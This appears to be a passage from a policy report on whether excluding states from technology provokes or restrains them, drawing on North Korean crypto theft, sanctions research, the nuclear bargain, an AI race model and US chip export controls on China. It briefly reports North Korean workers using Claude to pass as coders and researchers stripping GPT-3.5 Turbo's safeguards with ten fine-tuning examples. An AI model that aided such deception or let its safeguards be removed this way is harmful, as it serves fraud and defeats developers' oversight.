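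The Binance theft was equivalent to 22 per cent of North Korea's GDP in 2025, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026). TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for investigators, counts $12.8 billion stolen in 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Chainalysis, a rival firm, attributes more than $13 billion in thefts since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The totals differ because the firms don't always attribute the same thefts to North Korea.

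Chainalysis's annual figures for North Korean thefts rose from $660.5 million in 2023 to $1.34 billion in 2024, The Record reported, and then to about $2 billion in 2025. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM's $12.8 billion total, and without Binance its figure for 2026 would be only about $1 billion. A policy that persuaded North Korea to give up nine thefts out of ten might therefore save very little money if the country kept attempting the largest ones.

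North Korea does not keep everything it steals. By 23 November, American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion after the Binance theft, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That leaves at most about $3.5 billion, or 12 per cent of North Korea's GDP, and money launderers will take a share. Returning money is harder than freezing it, and the Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes the return of $28 million in early December as the first major recovery.

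Remote work is a steadier source of income. North Koreans use false identities to get remote programming jobs at foreign companies, and the UN panel estimated in 2024 that these workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States charged 14 people with helping them and agents seized 187 devices. Canada and its allies have warned employers that such workers are an "insider threat", according to *Canada, allies warn North Korea IT workers pose 'insider threat' abroad* (Global News).

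Some of this money goes directly to the arms industry. The pseudonymous security researcher samczsun writes in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat* that the department that runs the nuclear missile programme is the main source of the remote workers. The security firm DTEX found that $1.97 million of workers' payments passed through a sanctioned defence company between December 2025 and February 2026, according to SC Media's *North Korea's IT worker scheme funds Russia's war effort, report finds* (2026).

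AI has made the remote work easier. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic said that many of the workers it caught could not write code or professional English without Claude's help. North Korea used to spend years training people for this work, which limited how many it could send.

AI's role in the thefts is less clear. The Justice Department (2026) describes a scheme called FaceStealer as "Super Intelligence-Enabled", apparently meaning it used advanced AI. The hackers exploited people's trust in video calls and personal contacts, and stole more than $400 million in 18 months. TRM's analysts only speculate that North Korean hackers use AI to plan large thefts. After the Binance theft, the launderers moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but the analysis firm Elliptic thinks they used ordinary automation under human supervision. Another group posed as AI or blockchain companies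 to attract job applicants. It infected at least 30,000 devices in 100 countries but stole only about $10.5 million, as Greig (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries*.

### Would North Korea steal less if it could trade?

North Korea's dangerous behaviour began long before the first UN sanctions in 2006. Its diplomats were smuggling drugs in the 1970s, and it was selling missiles to Iran in the 1980s. Its main plutonium reactor started up in 1986. In 1989, investigators found high-quality counterfeit dollars that the United States later traced to North Korea. The country was never fully included in the world economy, because the United States had restricted trade with it since the Korean War, but it had subsidised trade with the Soviet Union until about 1990.

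North Korea's hacking also predates the toughest sanctions. In 2014 North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong Un. They wanted to punish Sony and suppress the film, and made no money from the attack. In February 2016, a month before the Security Council began to restrict North Korea's main exports, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

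The sanctions could still have increased the theft, and the timing gives this some support. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts began in 2017, as it was losing its export income and its remaining links to foreign banks. But cryptocurrency prices also rose sharply that year, so there was much more to steal. By TRM's count, North Korea accounted for only 7 per cent of the value of cryptocurrency thefts worldwide in 2020, after two full years of the toughest sanctions, and 85 per cent in 2026.

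North Korea's recent dealings with Russia provide a better test. If its government stole mainly because it had lost other income, theft should have fallen when that income returned. Lee cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war. This is more than $4 billion a year, well above its total exports before the 2016–2017 sanctions, but its thefts still grew. The estimate is uncertain, and payment for weapons and soldiers is not the kind of income that benefit sharing would provide. Still, this is evidence that extra money alone would not make the North Korean government steal less.

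Sanctions may also encourage theft by leaving the country with little to lose. A government that exports $3 billion of goods a year has to consider whether it will lose those exports if it commits a large theft. By 2018 North Korea had lost more than 90 per cent of its exports, so other governments had few economic penalties left to threaten. Criminologists similarly argue that a robber has less reason to leave witnesses alive if robbery and murder carry the same punishment.

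This is the most convincing argument that exclusion made North Korea's behavior worse, but exclusion probably explains only part of the theft. When the country had more trade to lose, it still counterfeited money and tested nuclear weapons. The loss of banking links may better explain why it steals cryptocurrency in particular, which its hackers can move without a bank's permission.

### Sanctions across many countries

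For the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg studied 204 cases since the First World War, not just famous failures such as these. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more out of 16 as a success.

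By this measure, 34 per cent of sanctions succeeded. They succeeded about half the time when the sanctioning government wanted a modest change of policy, but in only four of 19 cases when it wanted to stop a military adventure, such as Japan's war in China.

Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) disputed an earlier edition, which had listed 40 successes among 115 cases. Pape accepted only five. Of the other 35, he argued that force or the threat of it had decided 18, that the target had made no concession in eight, that six were not really economic sanctions, and that the evidence in three was too unclear to judge. On his count, the success rate was below 5 per cent. Elliott replied that Pape had set too strict a test by asking whether sanctions could replace force, when governments often use the two together.

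A failed sanction may only waste money, so a low success rate does not show that exclusion provokes anyone. Petrovics, in *The Right Tool* (2021), therefore compares ways to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by the dangerous reactions they might provoke as well as their chance of success. *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (Lektzian and Sprecher, 2007) found that pairs of countries were more likely to threaten or use force against each other after one had sanctioned the other. That fits the claim that exclusion provokes states, but governments also tend to sanction countries they are already close to fighting. As in the Japanese case, the approach of conflict may have led to the sanctions rather than the reverse.

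The evidence of harm inside the sanctioned country is stronger. Dursun Peksen's *Better or Worse?* (2009) used data from 1981 to 2000 and found that sanctioned governments committed more torture, political imprisonment, killings and disappearances. The broadest sanctions had the worst effects, and sanctions by several countries did more damage than those by one. Leaders can protect the soldiers and officials they need and leave everyone else to bear the hardship. Sanctions can therefore make a government more dangerous to its own citizens without making it any more likely to attack its neighbours.

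Sanctions can also create criminals. In *Criminalizing Consequences of Sanctions* (2005), Peter Andreas studied Yugoslavia, which was under UN sanctions for much of the 1990s. To get fuel and other goods, the government worked with smugglers, some of whom became rich and politically powerful. Smuggling businesses also developed in neighbouring countries. Many of these networks outlasted the sanctions, much as cybercrime in Eastern Europe may have outlasted the shortage of legal programming jobs.

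Something similar is happening with North Korea. TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, quickly sells stolen cryptocurrency to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, a researcher at DTEX told Greig. The launderers then bear the risk that someone will freeze the funds. They can offer the same service to other thieves, so sanctions on one state may help unrelated criminals. AI restrictions could do the same if they create a profitable trade in smuggled chips or resold access to models.

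### States that gave up before sanctions began

Records of sanctions leave out the governments that changed course because they feared sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this makes sanctions look much less effective than they are. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries seeking nuclear weapons. Since then, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting.

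An invented example shows how this can distort the record. Suppose 100 governments consider building a bomb and 80 decide against it because they fear sanctions. The other 20 go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and two give in. Anyone who studies only the 20 cases in which sanctions were imposed will find a success rate of 10 per cent, even though the policy stopped 82 of the 100 governments.

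Nicholas Miller of Brown University counts nearly a dozen countries that started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple that have done so since. Countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start one. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up programmes they had begun, despite serious threats from their neighbours.

Other things changed over the same period, including that more countries joined the treaty under which most states renounced nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology. Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, so they may have less need for nuclear weapons. Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book still found his case for American sanctions convincing.

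If Miller is right, exclusion can deter only governments that still have something to lose, which is a reason to share AI's gains widely. But sharing would work because the provider can take the benefits away, and developing countries complained about exactly this kind of dependence at the UN in September 2026.

### When exclusion restrains and when it provokes

South Korea and Taiwan, Japan, and North Korea all depended on imports and faced pressure from the United States, but they responded very differently.

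| | Way back in | Peaceful alternatives | Time pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | Credible: stop the programme and keep American support | Few | Low | Gave up the programme |
| Japan, 1941 | Only by leaving China, which the army refused to do | Almost none for oil | Severe | Attacked |
| North Korea since 2017 | Doubtful after the talks of 2019 | Trade with China and, later, Russia | Low | Kept its weapons and stole |

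A credible offer of continued or restored access seems to matter most. South Korea could keep American troops and trade if it stopped its nuclear weapons program, and it had good reason to believe the offer. Japan could have regained access to oil by giving up its conquests, but its army considered that unacceptable, and its leaders doubted that this would end American demands. A condition restrains a government only if its leaders are willing to meet it and believe that doing so will let them keep or regain access.

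The effect of having alternatives depends on whether a government can regain access by complying. A government with no other supplier is under more pressure to comply, as South Korea was, but if it can't or won't, force becomes more attractive. A government with other suppliers has less reason to comply or to attack. North Korea is in this position, and an analyst Lee quotes thinks stolen money and closer ties with Russia and China give Kim less reason to compromise over nuclear weapons.

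Time pressure led Japan's leaders to accept a risk they might otherwise have refused. Their fuel was running down and the US fleet was growing, so each month of talks reduced their chances in a war. This part of the case is the most relevant to reckless development, because a government that trails in AI may feel the same pressure.

These three conditions fit the cases partly because they were derived from them, and no one has tested them on a large sample. Losing access to new AI chips should also create less time pressure than losing access to oil, because a country can keep using the chips it has for years, whereas Japan's navy was using up its oil every day. The country's leaders would probably feel rushed only if they believed that a rival was about to gain a permanent lead.

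## Nuclear technology: sharing it in return for restraint

Unlike sanctions, which punish a government by taking something away, the nuclear bargain offers countries help with nuclear power, medicine and research if they promise not to build nuclear weapons. Advocates of sharing AI cite this precedent more often than any other. It is also old enough that we can see what happened to the countries that received help and to those that suppliers turned away.

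### How the bargain works

The United States first tried secrecy. A 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear knowledge even with Britain, whose scientists had helped make the first bombs. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 anyway, and Britain followed in 1952. In December 1953, in a speech to the UN known as "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower instead proposed that the nuclear powers share peaceful technology with other countries through an international agency. The United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries, trained their scientists and helped them build research reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, promotes nuclear technology and inspects it.

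Early recipients gave little in return beyond a promise of peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, set stricter terms:

- **Article II:** countries without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them.
- **Article III:** they accept IAEA inspections.
- **Article IV:** they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agree to help each other obtain it.
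- **Article VI:** all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, agree to negotiate towards disarmament.

The help in Article IV was a concession to countries without the bomb. As Stafford and Trager (2022) recount in *The IAEA Solution*, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a treaty that only stopped the spread of weapons. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Their signatures mattered because several of them could have built a bomb within a few years. From late 1967, the two superpowers revised the draft to guarantee access to civilian nuclear technology.

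The historian Dane Swango denies that this was an exchange. He points out that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and was willing to share technology with some countries outside the treaty. Practice later moved closer to the treaty's text. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, which Stafford and Trager cite, found that the prospect of help persuaded some states to join.

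President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be many more nuclear powers within a decade. There are nine today, although about 40 countries could build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but governments that never wanted nuclear weapons gave up little by signing, and others had American protection. Members can also exploit Article IV, which recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran cited it to justify enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear programme. A task force at Harvard's Belfer Center has since warned that an increase in nuclear-armed states is again possible.

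### India: help in return for a promise

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the type that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations, and to about 90 per cent for bombs. Plutonium forms inside uranium-fuelled reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. A country that can enrich or reprocess for peaceful purposes is therefore much closer to being able to build a bomb.

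In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. India promised to use both peacefully, but the agreements did not provide for inspections. Indian engineers, some of whom had trained in the United States, then built a reprocessing plant. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. Its government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise.

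Foreign help made India's bomb easier to build, but India's motive was the threat from China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. India also never joined the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. The case is strong evidence against sharing dangerous technology in return for a promise that nobody checks, but much weaker evidence against sharing it with inspections.

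Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, and the main exporters began to coordinate their rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India remained largely cut off from civilian nuclear trade until 2008. Being cut off slowed India's power programme but did not make India give up nuclear weapons, and it tested several more in 1998.

### Pakistan: denied supplies and a black market

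Pakistan's president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to seek a bomb in January 1972, weeks after Pakistan lost a war with India and lost the territory that became Bangladesh. He hoped to use plutonium, and Pakistan arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. But India's test had alarmed suppliers. Canada stopped providing fuel for Pakistan's only power reactor in 1976, and France abandoned the plant in 1978 under American pressure.

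By then Pakistan had another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He copied designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and took home the names of companies that made the parts. From the mid-1970s Pakistani buyers ordered those parts one at a time, often through front companies. Exporters controlled complete enrichment plants more tightly than valves, metal tubes and power supplies.

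China also helped Pakistan. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) reports that China's aid between 1981 and 1986 included highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. He dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, eighteen years after Bhutto's decision.

Khan then began selling through the network he had used for buying. Between 1987 and 2002, enrichment technology went from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received a weapon design. The business collapsed after American and British officials intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya in October 2003.

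Bhutto decided to seek a bomb before Pakistan was denied nuclear technology, so the denial did not cause that decision. It did push the programme towards buying in secret, and the people who learned how to do this later supplied three other governments. Smuggling networks in sanctioned Yugoslavia also outlasted their original purpose. These cases support Gomes's argument that restricting AI pushes people towards channels nobody supervises.

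This doesn't mean suppliers should have agreed to provide the technology. A French reprocessing plant could have given Pakistan plutonium for weapons, and perhaps let it build them sooner. Khan was able to steal the centrifuge designs only because a European company had let him work with them.

Other countries responded differently to denial. From the 1960s, the Soviet Union and China refused to give Egypt sensitive nuclear help, and Egypt never built a bomb. Iraq hid its programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. American intelligence found no identifiable weapons programme there in 1983, but by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon.

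### Does nuclear help lead to bombs?

Four studies have examined this question across many countries. They reach different answers partly because they count different kinds of help:

- Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries on peaceful nuclear cooperation, including training and research reactors.
- Kroenig counted only sensitive help: weapon designs, large amounts of bomb material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Twelve countries received it.
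- Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), counted IAEA aid projects related to reactors and their fuel, such as surveys for uranium.
- Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted power reactors in operation or under construction.

| Type of help | Period | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agreements | 1950–2000 | Starting a weapons programme or getting the bomb | More likely, especially for countries under threat |
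| Sensitive help | 1945–2000 | Getting the bomb | About 8 times the risk |
| IAEA fuel and reactor projects | 1972–2000 | Having a weapons programme in a given year | Chance rises from 0.14% to 0.75% when projects rise from 0.7 to 4.1 |
| Power reactors | 1954–2000 | Starting a weapons programme | 1.4 times the odds, but statistically indistinguishable from no effect |

All four could be misleading, because suppliers do not choose recipients at random. In separate research, Fuhrmann found that countries give civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies and to befriend the enemies of their enemies. Such recipients may have stronger reasons than most countries to want a bomb.

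Suppose 20 countries face serious threats and 80 do not. Ten per cent of the threatened countries and 1 per cent of the others will start a weapons programme, whether or not anyone helps them. If suppliers help 15 countries from each group, 5.5 per cent of the helped countries will start a programme, compared with 1.6 per cent of the rest. Help will appear to more than triple the risk, even though it has no effect.

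To try to deal with this, Kroenig matched each recipient with a similar country that had received nothing, using wealth, rivalries, alliances and other measures. This raised the recipients' estimated risk of getting the bomb to more than 13 times that of similar countries. But no data set measures how badly a government wants a bomb, and determined governments look harder for help. When Kroenig compared only countries that already had weapons programmes, those that received sensitive help had about 4.4 times the risk of the others, roughly half his main estimate. The estimates also rest on few cases, since only three of the twelve recipients had the bomb by 2000. North Korea became the fourth in 2006.

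Brown and Kaplow found that countries that started weapons programmes had tended to receive more fuel and reactor projects as much as three years earlier. This suggests that the aid encouraged them, although the evidence for the three-year lag is weak. Among countries that already had programmes, aid three years earlier did not predict whether they would continue. These governments may simply have been asking for aid that would be useful for weapons. Checks on such requests were poor. Between 1998 and 2006 the US government flagged 1,565 projects as possible risks, and only 3 per cent of them came with any description beyond a title.

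Miller's study has the opposite selection problem. If suppliers refuse to build power stations for the most dangerous governments, power stations will look safer than they are. He found that outsiders had prevented construction in only one country, Libya, so this probably doesn't explain much of his result. A bigger difficulty is that weapons programmes are rare. His figures imply that about 15 began in the period he studied, four of them in countries with a power reactor built or under construction. One of the four was Iran, where construction had stopped because of war.

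Miller also leaves out research reactors, such as CIRUS, the source of India's plutonium, because he wanted to study power stations. Fuhrmann's broader measure covers help with research reactors, but it also includes more than twenty countries that signed agreements on nuclear power and never began to build a power station. Both findings may be correct, because training, small reactors and designs could make weapons more likely even if large power programmes do not.

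None of the four studies found that countries without nuclear help were clearly more likely to seek the bomb. Many of these countries had never asked for help, so not all of them had really been excluded. Still, if exclusion had often driven governments towards weapons, studies that compared countries with and without help should have shown some sign of it.

### Why power stations can restrain governments

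Miller found two reasons why nuclear power stations do not lead to more weapons programmes, even though they bring a country closer to a bomb.

Nuclear power programmes attract attention. Foreign companies deliver equipment, inspectors visit, and spies know which buildings to watch. Miller examined 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking the bomb and found that agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments where the country had a power programme and 52 per cent where it did not. Countries that sought the bomb alongside nuclear power were also more than three times as likely to be under American sanctions in a given year.

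The other reason is that a nuclear power programme gives a government something to lose. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that angered its suppliers could lose electricity as well as trade.

Sweden shows how this dependence can develop. Its leaders set up a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for bombs would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. Swedish engineers then concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. Sweden would have to buy that fuel from the United States, which kept the price low and required inspections. As a result, the energy programme made weapons very costly to pursue.

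Taiwan faced a similar choice in 1977, when the United States objected to its nuclear activities. Most officials at one meeting thought Taiwan had to give way, because nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden and Taiwan both had other reasons for restraint, including their relations with the United States, so fuel alone doesn't explain their decisions.

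South Africa was harder to influence. It built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, partly because its leaders believed the sanctions would continue until apartheid ended, whatever they did about the bomb. As with Japan in 1941, the threat of exclusion stopped working when leaders saw no acceptable way to regain access.

Whether sharing restrains a government may therefore depend on whether the supplier can later take the benefits away. Canada could stop sending fuel, but it could not take back what Indian scientists had learned.

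### When a leader gains by sharing

Stafford and Trager turned the nuclear bargain into a mathematical model of an AI race. It has two players, a leader and a laggard, which could be states or groups of companies that states influence. In each period, the following happens:

1. Each player decides whether to pay for research.
2. Research may produce a discovery, which adds one unit to that player's knowledge. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both players.
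3. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner gains in every later period and the loser pays a cost in every later period. Neither knows in advance how close the breakthrough is.
4. If the race continues, the player with more knowledge can share some of it.

Knowledge is worth more to a player who has it alone. If each unit is worth *v*, the benefits in each period are:

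**laggard's benefit = shared units × v/2**

**leader's benefit = shared units × v/2 + units only the leader has × v**

Suppose *v* is 2, the leader has 10 units and the laggard has 8 of those units. The leader receives 12 per period (8 + 4) and the laggard 8. The leader then discovers an eleventh unit. If it keeps everything to itself, it receives 14. If it gives the laggard one of its older units, it receives only 13 and the laggard 9.

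The leader may still gain by sharing if the laggard agrees to do no research in return. Under this deal, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. There are also fewer failures, since only one player is experimenting. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. If either player cheats, the deal ends and they race.

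Whether both prefer the deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. When the laggard is very close, it would rather try to win. When it is very far behind, the leader has little to fear and may prefer to keep its discoveries. In one example Stafford and Trager computed, the deal works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

It does not always apply. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard far behind the leader may stop racing without any deal. If failures are costly enough, the leader may share even with a laggard that far behind, to stop its risky experiments. If ordinary discoveries are extremely valuable, both players race however far apart they are.

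Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. In the example, the penalty for losing the race is 4 per period. When Stafford and Trager reduced it to 1, the laggard would accept a deal however large the gap, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to offer one.

The possibility of cheating does not necessarily ruin the bargain either. The laggard could do research in secret, but it would have to pay for the work and risk a failure that exposed it. Stafford and Trager found that secret research is often not worth the expense and risk when transformative AI is far away or when failures are likely or damaging. If the breakthrough seems close, secret research is more tempting, and a leader that expects it will not share. The leader could also hide its own discoveries, but requiring it to share something at fixed intervals can sometimes solve that problem.

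Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind each year, until it can no longer threaten to catch up and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing first, so the deal may never begin. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take it and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids both problems because the laggard stays close enough to punish a broken promise. In other versions of the model, though, only payments work.

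The share of AI's profits that GovAI suggested promising to rivals could unravel in the same way as these payments.

The model also leaves out the danger that India illustrates, that a laggard will turn shared technology into a weapon. Stafford and Trager exclude it by assuming that technology the leader has already tested causes no failures when the laggard uses it. In the model, the laggard's bargaining power comes from its ability to race. The superpowers made concessions in the 1960s because several countries were close to a bomb. A government with no chips and few engineers can't threaten to race, so in the model a leader has no reason to share with most of the countries that lack AI.

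### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

Nuclear inspectors deal with material they can measure, but no inspectorate could track every copy of an AI model. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras. An AI model is a file. Even a very large one fits on a few portable hard drives, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. Gomes notes that by 2025 a single website, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models.

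Power reactors also need new fuel every year or two, so suppliers regularly have a chance to stop helping. A downloaded model keeps working without its developer's help. Access through a company's servers is much more like supplying reactor fuel, because the company can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. A government that wants to use the nuclear bargain as a model for AI would therefore do better to share access to hosted systems than to hand over the models. But developing countries complained at the UN about this kind of dependence, and open-weight models give them an alternative.

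AI's civilian uses are also harder to separate from its harmful ones. Uranium for a power station will not explode like a bomb, and enriching it further takes a plant that inspectors can look for. The same plant can make fuel or bomb material, but the need for further enrichment gives inspectors time to notice. A model that finds security flaws for a bank can find them for a thief without any change. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes undo that training even when the model stays on the company's own servers. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's own customisation service.

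Compute is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Advanced chips are physical objects, few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Gomes proposes chips that keep a secure record of large training runs and limit unverified work. He thinks this would need an international body with a role similar but not identical to the IAEA's. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal modelled on Atoms for Peace, also centres on hardware.

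Inspecting compute would help much more against reckless development than against misuse. It could reveal a government secretly training a frontier model, at least until better methods reduced the number of chips needed. It would do little about a fraudster running a downloaded model on an ordinary computer. Chips already in use have no such recording features, and replacing them would take years.

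Restraint would also require countries to give up more than it did with nuclear weapons. A country that renounced the bomb could still have all the nuclear electricity it wanted, and many governments had never planned to build a bomb. With AI, the most dangerous systems are often also the most profitable. A government that promised not to develop frontier models would give up a possible source of income and military strength, and rely on a rival to supply both. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the ordinary discoveries may be so valuable that no deal can stop the race.

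## US chip export controls on China since 2022

Computing power is the easiest part of AI to restrict because it depends on physical chips. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the best AI chips from China, the largest deliberate exclusion in AI so far. Unlike most excluded countries, China had the engineers, money and companies to respond. Its developers adapted, learned from American models and found chips elsewhere. Their visible safety work is about equal to that of the least careful American developers and less than that of the most careful, but the export controls explain little of that shortfall.

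### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, issues the controls. The first rule required licences for the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The US government said China was using such chips for weapons and repression, so here too a dispute about conduct came before the exclusion.

The policy has since changed direction several times. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) gives a timeline of the main changes, and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the brief halt to sales in 2025.

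| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for the best AI chips; Nvidia, the main maker, designs slower versions for China |
| October 2023 | BIS restricts the slower versions too; Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | President Biden's administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which covers the whole world |
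| April–July 2025 | President Trump's administration halts H20 sales, then lets them resume |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the much stronger H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad |

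The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, such as Britain and Japan, could have bought chips almost freely. About 120 countries in the middle tier, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could each have bought up to roughly 50,000 advanced chips until 2027, although companies that met security conditions could have bought more. BIS would have refused nearly all sales to the lowest tier, about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia.

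Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026. The middle-tier countries responded to their partial exclusion from AI inputs by lobbying against it.

China has also restricted its own purchases. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and in September it told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. Some of China's exclusion is therefore self-imposed, which suggests that its government is more interested in ending its reliance on US chips than in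 getting access to them.

By late 2026 it was getting harder for Chinese companies to buy American chips or to use them in foreign data centres. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 19 November BIS began to require licences for chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply Chinese companies with compute above a threshold equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipments. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that the chips will be sent on to China.

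### How much compute China lost

China makes some of its own AI chips. Production has grown, but estimates of its size vary. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's AI chips would together provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026, which means Huawei would fall further behind despite growing quickly.

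The controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Cambricon, a smaller company, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls may achieve what Chinese subsidies could not. This is an investor's view of future sales, but Cambricon's growth supports the claim that the controls help Chinese chipmakers.

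Smugglers have also supplied China with chips. Gomes cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that estimate is right, prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade.

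In a newer and much larger estimate, the research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so this could mean about a million chips with similar power needs. Smuggled chips may be missing from the customs records behind Epoch AI's estimate, so China's real share of the world's AI compute may be above 10 per cent.

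The US government has started to put more of the burden on sellers. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that in late November Nvidia promised to make smaller cloud companies verify who is using its chips and where. Days later senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

The smuggling supports Gomes's argument about unsupervised channels, but Chinese companies seem to want the chips mostly for commercial models they would have built anyway.

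### Research spending and patents

Chinese companies may have responded to exclusion by doing more research of their own. The best-known example is Huawei, which the United States put on a trade blacklist called the Entity List in May 2019 and cut off from advanced chip factories in 2020. Huawei's research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 179.7 billion in 2024, or from about 14 to 21 per cent of revenue.

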